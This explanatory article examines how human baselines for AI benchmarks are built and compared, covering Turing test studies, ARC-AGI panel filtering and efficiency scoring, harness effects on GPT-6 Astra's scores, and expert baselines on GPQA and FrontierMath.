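# Human baselines and AGI: which human should a machine have to match?

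## How can people fail a test of human-level intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with the breadth of human mental ability. Definitions differ on how good it has to be across that breadth. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition called for solving varied problems in varied contexts and made no comparison with humans. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", as quoted by Deni Ellis Béchard in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Gubrud and OpenAI both compare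 the machine with humans, but neither specifies which humans.

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To tell whether a score of 70% is above or below human level, someone also has to give the tasks to people, whose result is the human baseline. The anchor is the kind of person whose performance sets the standard, such as a typical adult or an expert.

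Many people score below the human baseline on such tests, often simply because the baseline is an average. But some baselines are higher than any single person's score, and people fail some tests for reasons that have little to do with ability. The explanation depends on who took the test, under what conditions, and how the researchers combined the answers into one number.

### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

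People differ a lot even on one narrow task. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 46 people each played 100 rounds of a game in which random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Their success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, with most between 55% and 67%, and the best language models fell within the human range. A hypothetical model with a 70% success rate would beat most of these players but lose to the best.

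Researchers also recruit very different groups of people, any of which could appear on a chart under the label "human". *RAIL* (2026), a test of listening ability, recruited 24 adults with normal hearing and no special expertise. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive capabilities in language models, recruited twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve IT engineers. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in designing experiments, hired 24 people with directly relevant research experience from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

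Studies also differ in which tools participants may use and how they are paid. *AwarenessBench* gave participants up to five hours and paid them $70 if their work passed quality checks. They could use calculators and electronic dictionaries but no search engines or chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 online workers £15 an hour and let them consult the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so its "human" score is partly a score for people with AI help. In *TasteVal*, experts had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field, and an AI model wrote their code, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI because that was the skill being tested.

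Practice also affects human scores. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) estimated human accuracy on the same set of two-choice questions at three stages. Undergraduates with no training got 81% by majority vote. After training they averaged 90% or 92.5%, depending on whether the average includes a person who failed the qualifying test. In the formal round their accuracy was almost 97%. The comparison is rough because the untrained figure rests on 20 questions, and the last figure measures the annotators' first answers against a final key that came from checking and revising the same data. Still, a model that scored 88% would be above human level by the first figure and below it by the others.

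Burnell and colleagues propose testing people and AI systems under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Matching these conditions is difficult. An AI system includes a harness, the software that feeds the model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that a system could then count as more intelligent because of its tools, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Psychologists usually restrict tools when they test people.

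### Four people, four questions

Even when the participants and conditions are beyond reproach, the arithmetic can produce a "human" score that no human achieved. Suppose four people take a test of four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Ben | wrong | right | right | wrong | 50% |
| Chloe | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
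| David | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% |

The average score, meaning the share of questions each person gets right, averaged over everyone tested, is 50%, and the best individual score is also 50%. But each question was solved by two people, so the group scores 100% if a question counts as solved when at least two people get it right. This is a panel score, which is the share of questions that at least a set number of people in a group solved, even if no one person solved them all.

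Now suppose an AI takes the test and gets three questions right. Its score of 75% is higher than that of any person in the room, but 25 points below the panel score for "humans". If the requirement rises from two people to three, the panel score drops to zero and the AI leads "humans" by 75 points, even though nobody's answers have changed.

The example is extreme because the four people's strengths complement each other so neatly. If Ana knew everything the others knew, her score and the panel score would be much closer. But large panels produce a gap between individual and panel scores even without this arrangement. Suppose each person has an independent 50% chance of solving each question. The expected share of questions that at least two people solve is 69% with four people and 99% with ten, while the average individual score stays at 50%. Adding people cannot lower a panel score if the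 required number of solvers stays fixed.

Real benchmarks use several of these methods. *RAIL* averaged its listeners' scores, which came to 64% on the auditory-processing tasks overall and between 45% and 89% on particular kinds of task. Seven listeners covered the 640 test items between them, so this average is a composite. In *TasteVal*, at least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers took the best attempt as the expert baseline. To match that baseline on every task, an AI has to equal the strongest expert who attempted each one. The leaderboard of ARC-AGI, a family of visual puzzle tests, gives humans 100%, although many people fail the puzzles.

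The best result on each task is also a less reliable measure than the average. It tends to rise when researchers hire more experts, even though no expert has become any better. Burnell and colleagues considered asking AI systems to match the highest human score in a sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They prefer to report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms, separately for each mental faculty.

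### People who fail the Turing test

People were failing a test of being human long before modern benchmarks existed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, who each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing predicted that with machines around the year 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. This figure is often attached to the test, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a prediction and never the pass mark.

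The Turing test needs no separate human baseline, because the interrogator compares the machine directly with a person. Whenever the interrogator picks the machine as the human, that person has failed to be identified as the human.

At the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, some judges mistook a person for a computer. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), written by one of the contest's referees, describes what happened. Ten judges conversed with six programs and two people, each on a single topic, then ranked them from least to most human and marked where they thought the machines ended and the humans began. By Shieber's count, three judges took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a machine. Robert Epstein, the organiser, counted only two judges who mistook a person for a computer. At least one judge thought that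 no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Five judges accepted as human a program that produced "whimsical conversation", mostly by repeating their own words back to them. Both people still had a better average rank than any of the programs, so whether Clay failed depends on whether one looks at the average or at individual verdicts.

Later experiments found the same thing at scale. Many used a simpler two-party format, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that interrogators accepted real people as human in 66% of games. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 67% in a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations. *Human or Machine?* (2026) used speech instead of text, and its judges correctly identified about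 70% of conversations between humans. Across the three studies, real people failed about 30% to 34% of the time.

A suspicious interrogator in a two-party test can fail everybody, though, which makes those figures hard to interpret. Turing's three-party format removes this problem because exactly one of the two witnesses is human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and the results first circulated in 2025. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Some models received only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to act as a young, introverted person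 who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

| AI witness | Length of game | Interrogator picked the AI | Interrogator picked the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | up to 5 minutes | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | up to 5 minutes | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | up to 5 minutes | 38% | 62% |
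| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | up to 5 minutes | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | up to 5 minutes | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | up to 5 minutes | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 41% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 83% |

The five-minute figures come from 1,023 games. GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the real people significantly more often than chance in both groups of participants. The right-hand column shows that witnesses from the same pool of people won 79% of the time against GPT-4o but 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona, so their score depended on which machine they faced.

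Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a given person does. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and most made small talk. One of the most accurate reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something the interrogator assumed any AI would know. Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare had caused the same problem 35 years earlier. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models win by making the kind of mistakes people make, and that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

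To help it come across as human, GPT-4.5 was also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, and without this persona its win rate halved. The human witnesses had no such coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have equalled the model if they had been given the same instructions. Nobody has reported that experiment here, but it would be cheap to run.

The 15-minute games came from the researchers' own replication, which had 205 new online participants and 396 games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5. It scored 59%, only marginally above chance, but the humans still did not outperform it in these longer conversations.

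An independent team, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), has since run the three-party test in Finnish, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to do worse in Finnish because models are trained on less of it and colloquial Finnish differs sharply from the written language. They also had the model write its own role prompt from the human players' instructions, which reduces the coaching problem. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. That is chance level, though 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side. Judges did worst when they relied on language style, most often by treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

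Clay's three misclassifications and the undergraduates' losses are not evidence that any of them lacked intelligence. Someone who gets 37% in a guessing game has done badly at what the game measures, but someone whom a judge takes for a computer may have done nothing badly. Researchers therefore need to find out why people failed a test before drawing conclusions about where human level lies.

### How much a baseline can bear

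That diagnosis requires decent data, and the data are often poor. Kevin Wei and co-authors reviewed the use of human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a 2026 paper by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues including Wei, tries to place scores on a scale for the whole world population. It summarises the faults that such reviews have found: small samples or samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no report of statistical uncertainty.

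Small samples make human baselines less precise than one might expect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average of twelve people has a 95% margin of error of about six points in each direction, so a model that scores four points higher has not clearly beaten the human average. If the model and the people answer different questions, the model may also lead only because its questions were easier. *RAIL* avoided this problem by rescoring the models on the same 640 items that the listeners heard.

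Baselines can be inconsistent even within one benchmark. SuperGLUE is a set of ten natural language understanding (NLU) tasks on which developers once competed to claim superhuman performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) audits its human scores. On a word-meaning task, the human score of 80% is the average of four annotators' scores, each on a partly different set of 100 items. On other tasks, the human score comes from a majority vote, which cancels out individual mistakes and usually gives a higher score when most people know the answer. Annotators' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. A model's margin over humans on one SuperGLUE task is therefore not directly comparable with its margin on another.

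Better reporting would at least let readers see this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and cites Wei's review throughout its guidance on baselines. To meet the minimum standard, developers must report the number of people who took the test, their qualifications and scores, the time they were allowed and the resources they could use. If developers call these people experts, they must state their field and their education or amount of experience. To meet the standard in full, developers must also describe recruitment, incentives, statistical uncertainty, the time people actually spent on a typical question, and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer some other comparison.

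McCaslin and colleagues worry in particular about people who had too little time or reason to try, because a low baseline makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. A panel score has the opposite effect, making a model look less capable than it is. Readers can't detect either error when a chart shows only a single bar labelled "human".

### Three anchors

Careful reporting doesn't settle whose performance should count. The typical-adult anchor is the performance of an ordinary member of the population. To measure it, Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The expert anchor is the performance of people chosen for their training or experience in the field being tested, like the researchers who took part in *TasteVal*. The idealised-human anchor is what a person could do without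 ordinary limits such as slips, fatigue, lack of time or narrow training.

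## Why do ARC-AGI leaderboards give humans 100% when many people fail?

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, runs three puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. The puzzles are new to the test-taker and require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. The foundation gives humans 100% on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 because it kept only puzzles that at least two people on a panel had solved. That score doesn't depend on how well the average person did.

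Individuals score much lower than 100%. The average on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is probably around half, and most attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games end before the last level.

### Two testers and 1,729 crowd workers

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result.

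ARC Prize's own human scores on this test come from two people, who got 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and between them solved every one (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) associates scores above 97% with people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution", so these two were probably not typical.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested more typical people, giving the public puzzles to 1,729 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most workers received five random puzzles from either the training set or the harder evaluation set. They had three attempts and unlimited time for each puzzle, and they earned $10 plus a possible $1 bonus.

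| Attempts allowed | Average score, training set | Average score, evaluation set | Evaluation puzzles that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The last column is a panel score, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one person solved it. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle. With two attempts, the average worker failed 40% of these puzzles, but only 2% were solved by nobody.

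The averages are somewhat uncertain because about a quarter of the people in the evaluation group left early. The three-attempt average would drop from 64% to 56% if every missing answer were a failure, and rise to 69% if every one were a success. LeGris and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic.

Individual results were also uneven. About a third of the evaluation group solved every puzzle they tried, and 17% solved none. If everyone had the same 64% chance of solving each of five puzzles, fewer than 1% of people would fail all five. Some of the 17% left after only a puzzle or two, which makes solving none more likely, but early exits probably don't explain the whole difference.

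These numbers already posed a problem in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first score above the "nominal human baseline". It was well above the crowd workers' average but about ten points below the two testers' scores. The comparison is rough because the three sets of puzzles were not identical, but no plausible adjustment would put the crowd workers' average and the two testers' scores all above o3's score or all below it.

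### Why ARC-AGI-2 could not have given humans less than 100%

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the same format but had harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people from varied occupations, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. Each person earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved.

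The researchers kept a candidate puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. About a third of the candidates had more than one test grid, and for these, solving one grid was enough at this stage. The researchers report that, after further checks, each puzzle in the final test had been solved by at least two people.

With ten testers, this filter lets through many puzzles that most people cannot solve. Suppose only one person in five can solve a puzzle. The chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is 62%, so it will probably enter the test and count as one that "humans" can solve.

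Chollet and colleagues give several success rates for the average person, but none is specific to the semi-private set, the 120 hidden puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score commercial models. People solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including those from puzzles that the researchers later dropped. Other ways of combining the results give 66% and 75%, though the easier training puzzles probably raise the 75% figure.

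The researchers' chart of how many people solved each puzzle allows a better estimate. It suggests that the average person gets about half the puzzles on a test where the leaderboard gives humans 100%. The semi-private puzzles had about 4.8 solvers each, and ARC Prize has said that nine or ten people attempted a typical puzzle, which gives an average of between 48% and 53%. The true figure could be lower if the chart counts some partial solutions.

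People may fail partly because many of the puzzles are hard. Some need an idea that most people won't think of in a few minutes. As the example above shows, such a puzzle stays in the test if just two testers solve it, even if they were lucky or unusually able.

Ambiguity could also explain some failures. Some puzzles have more than one reasonable reading, which is partly why ARC Prize allows two guesses. If a puzzle had three equally good readings, even a perfect solver would fail it a third of the time. But such puzzles can't be common, because AI systems now score close to 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the foundation's latest contest solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

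This evidence against ambiguity is a little weaker than it looks, because an AI system that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles may have learned which readings the designers prefer, while the human testers had only a short tutorial. ARC Prize suspects that models have had such practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third test, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's scheme for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt never mentioned colours or ARC-AGI. Even so, ambiguity is unlikely to account for most of the human failures.

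ARC Prize's payment scheme probably lowered people's scores as well. The median solved grid took 2.2 minutes, so someone who spent ten minutes on a hard puzzle gave up roughly $20 they could have earned by skipping it and solving easier ones. Chollet and colleagues also treated any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked briefly at a puzzle and moved on counted as failing it. Success rates alone can't distinguish people who couldn't solve a puzzle from people who skipped it to earn more.

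### Most attempts at the ARC-AGI-3 games fail

ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which black pieces move together with their mirror images, and the player has to discover that the aim is to cover every yellow target. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels add new rules or combine old ones.

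ARC Prize tested the games in San Francisco on members of the public. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize post that released the data, reports 458. ARC Prize paid participants $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level.

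ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games. This is a selection, with the total for all 25:

| Game | Attempts | Full solves | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| g50t | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

People finished the game in 42% of attempts. The game lp85 accounts for an unusually large share of attempts, but weighting every game equally raises the figure only to 45%. On 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players reached the end.

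A full solve is a strict standard, and some people who fell short came close. Only two of 14 players finished all nine levels of bp35, but four more finished eight. Many players also gave up. The median failed attempt across the study lasted 5.9 of the 20 minutes available, and players could earn more by moving on to an easier game.

The completion rate is higher because ARC Prize ignored attempts of 30 actions or fewer and removed the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort. The public games are also easier by design than the 110 private ones, which ARC Prize calls "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI". The completion rate on the games that determine official scores is therefore probably below 42%.

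### How the ARC-AGI-3 score works

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it scores efficiency as well as success. For each level that an AI completes, the scoring program divides the human baseline's number of actions by the AI's number of actions, squares the result and caps it at 1.15:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

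If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level score is 0.01, or 1%. An AI that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 10 gets 100%. Only actions in the game count, so an AI can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* resolves this by setting the maximum at 115%, which an AI reaches when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

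The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an AI that completes the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over all games.

This scoring can rank an AI that finishes a game below one that doesn't. An AI that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%. Another that matches the baseline on the first three levels but never completes the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%. Someone who sees only the final score can't tell whether the AI finished the game slowly or completed only some levels efficiently.

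### The "median human" is better than the median human

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-best first-time player. ARC Prize soon replaced this with the median player. It explains that on at least one level, an early uninformed choice decided whether the best result was still possible, so a strict baseline partly measured luck. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because a player could beat the baseline on nearly every level and still lose points for a single bad one. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

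ARC Prize's new baseline still leaves out the people who failed. It is the median among those who completed the level, and if there are two middle players, ARC Prize uses the slower one. Suppose ten people attempt a level and five complete it. The baseline is the third-best finisher, who is also third out of all ten. If the people who failed counted as slower than everyone else, the median would fall between the slowest finisher and someone who never finished.

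This bias varies by level. All ten players finished r11l, so the baseline for its last level is the sixth-best result of the ten, which fairly represents a typical player. On the last level of bp35, the baseline is the second-best result of 14 players. Because fewer people reach the later levels, the baseline is hardest to match on the levels that are weighted most heavily.

The same problem affects research on how people play. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. People described the rules of a game in rough, qualitative terms in 50% of runs, compared with 14% for AI systems. But all 144 human runs in the analysis were successful, and people who fail may think quite differently.

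Counting only people who finish makes the baseline harder to beat, so a low AI score looks worse than it would against a typical person, and a high one is more impressive.

### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI score was 0.5%. The scores below are for the semi-private games, the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

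| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | ARC Prize's | 0.20% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results. With OpenAI's harness and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so these figures understate Astra's lead over everyone tested. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the same kind of harness.

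Astra is efficient in its use of actions but expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Astra's two September scores differ by 37 points even though the underlying model is the same. ARC Prize's standard harness gives the model the current state of the game and any notes it wrote for itself, but discards its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI's harness keeps that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it becomes too long. The choice of harness affects the score more than the reasoning setting does. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

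OpenAI used the 99.9% figure to support its claim that AGI had arrived, and much of the coverage compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models ran in different harnesses. In the same harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled GPT-5.6's scores. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of the game cd82 in OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard got past level 1.

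Han and colleagues took the effect apart in more detail. They started with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the public games and improved the harness one step at a time:

| Change to the harness | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official setup, with the grid as text | 13.3% |
| Show the grid as an image | 47.3% |
| Raise the limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
| Keep one continuous conversation | 65.8% |
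| Add two files for notes, with advice on using them | 70.1% |
| Store every past image and let the model look back | 94.1% |
| Let the model read exact pixel colours | 99.0% |

The size of each gain depends on the order of the steps. Images made a large difference at the start, but when the researchers put text grids back into the finished harness, the model did about as well as with images. The same harness raised Claude Opus 5.0's score from 40.7% to 100%, and the model used 7,302 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135.

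The human testers could see the screen and remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a harness that preserves a model's reasoning seems to give a fairer comparison than one that erases it after every move. But Han and colleagues' finished harness also lets the model call up a perfect copy of every earlier screen, which no human tester could do. ARC Prize makes a similar point about a third harness, in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs, while the testers had no scratch pad and no way to run code.

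ARC Prize still thinks that an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Using that harness also lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms. It now publishes both kinds of result.

### Did the scoring exaggerate the early gap?

"Humans 100%, AI under 1%" was the headline result in March 2026, and critics objected almost immediately. Much of the argument took place in lairv's Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3*, where one commenter copied in a list of complaints by the X user scaling01. The main complaint was that the two percentages measured different things. The human figure meant that at least two people had finished each game, while the AI figure measured efficiency against the second-best player on each level, then the baseline.

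The critic also estimated how an ordinary person would score under the rules used for AI. If the median person completes 60% of the levels and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player, they score about 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or 27%. Someone who completes 30% of the levels and takes three times as many actions as that player scores about 3%. These inputs are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a competent person could score far below 100%.

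Another commenter proposed replaying the actions of a randomly chosen human player in each game and scoring them as if an AI had made them. ARC Prize's public table gives an upper limit on this score for five games, because ten people played each one and the table lists how far all ten got. A score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Averaged over the players, this limit is 100% for r11l, 74% for ar25, 71% for vc33, 46% for ft09 and 44% for ka59. Randomly chosen players would therefore score at most 67% on average across the five games, before any deduction for inefficiency. These five have a higher completion rate than the other public games, so the limit for all 25 is probably lower.

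Chollet replied in the thread that the scoring formula came from a standard measure in robot navigation, that squaring the ratio was meant to discount brute-force attempts, and that the weights rewarded progress beyond the tutorial levels. He also denied that the baseline was elitist. He wrote that many testers were unemployed or underemployed, and that even the best used far more actions than necessary. He thought most people in the thread would easily beat the second-best player.

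ARC Prize argued that a general intelligence should not need a harness designed for a particular test. Its best evidence came from a harness that researchers at Duke University built with knowledge of three of the public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without this harness and 97.1% with it, but it scored 0% on the game bp35 either way. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses encode strategies that work on some games but not others.

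The critics also disliked a rule that stopped an AI once it had taken five times the human number of actions on a level. ARC Prize said this made almost no difference, since an AI that slow would score at most 4% on the level. But a model that is stopped also can't reach the later levels, which ARC Prize's reply doesn't account for. Still, Han and colleagues gained only about four points by raising the limits on actions and time, so the rule seems to matter little compared with memory or images.

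The squared penalty probably didn't cause the low scores either. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning, and found that the models failed mostly because they misunderstood the games. They noticed what a button did without working out why it mattered, or mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris or Breakout. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of the game ka59 with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second because it kept applying that theory. It scored 2.0% on that game, and perfect efficiency on the first level would have raised its score to only 3.6%.

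The weights had a bigger effect on such runs. If every level counted equally, one of seven levels would be 14% of the game. Equal weights would have made the AI's headline score less dramatic, but the model would still have been far behind the human players.

The choice of harness widened the gap much more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects developers' self-reported results, lists a coding agent from the Duke researchers at 50.2% on the public games, dated twelve days before the official launch. The upper limit for a random person's score on five of those games was 67%. This doesn't show that AI was nearly level with people in March, because the public set is easier and the researchers had designed the agent around three of its games. A harness with memory and code also didn't guarantee a high score. In May, ARC Prize's own adaptation of OpenClaw, which has both,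 scored only 5.2% on the same games. But the gap between a typical person and the best available AI system was much smaller than the gap between 100% and 0.5%.

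## What does a score mean on a test that almost no human can pass?

Someone can fail an ARC-AGI game by being impatient or unlucky, but almost everyone would fail GPQA, FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam because they haven't done the years of specialised study the questions require.

Test makers went this far above typical ability because their easier tests had reached saturation, meaning top systems scored too high for the tests to separate them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *Humanity's Last Exam* because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which draws on first-hand experience of inventing problems for the FrontierMath test, describes that test as a direct response to an AI's silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI scored 2% on FrontierMath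 at launch and was not expected to exceed 5% for years, but it reached 10% to 25% within months.

The harder tests have no natural pass mark, because beating ordinary people means little when they score near zero. Someone has to choose a stronger comparison, such as one specialist, a team of specialists, or the best answer any of them gives. The answer key also becomes hard to check, because few people know enough to judge it.

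These are the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement that launched the model in September 2026:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 73.2% | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% | 63.6% | not given |

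### What "expert level" means on GPQA

GPQA is a multiple-choice science test, and Diamond is the subset that AI companies usually report. GPQA's human baselines come from experts in each question's field and from skilled people in other fields who can search the web. The second group's results help show whether a question requires training in the field or just a good search.

"Expert level" on GPQA therefore combines a chemist's score on chemistry questions, a physicist's on physics questions and a biologist's on biology questions. Suppose each expert gets 90% in their own field and 40% in the other two. The expert baseline is 90%, but if the three fields have equal numbers of questions, each expert would get only 57% on the whole test. A model that scores 80% in every field would be below expert level in each one but would still beat all three experts on the whole test.

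The fairer comparison depends on the purpose. The 90% is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to replace a biochemist, and the 57% is the relevant one for someone asking whether a machine knows more science than any one person.

GPQA scores are no longer much help in telling which model is best, because the five models in the table are within 2.3 percentage points of each other.

### Eight teams at MIT

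A program can mark the answers to FrontierMath problems. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, each answer has to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Automatic marking also makes a test with hundreds of problems practical. FirstProof, a project that asks for proofs instead, uses batches of only ten problems because people have to check the proofs.

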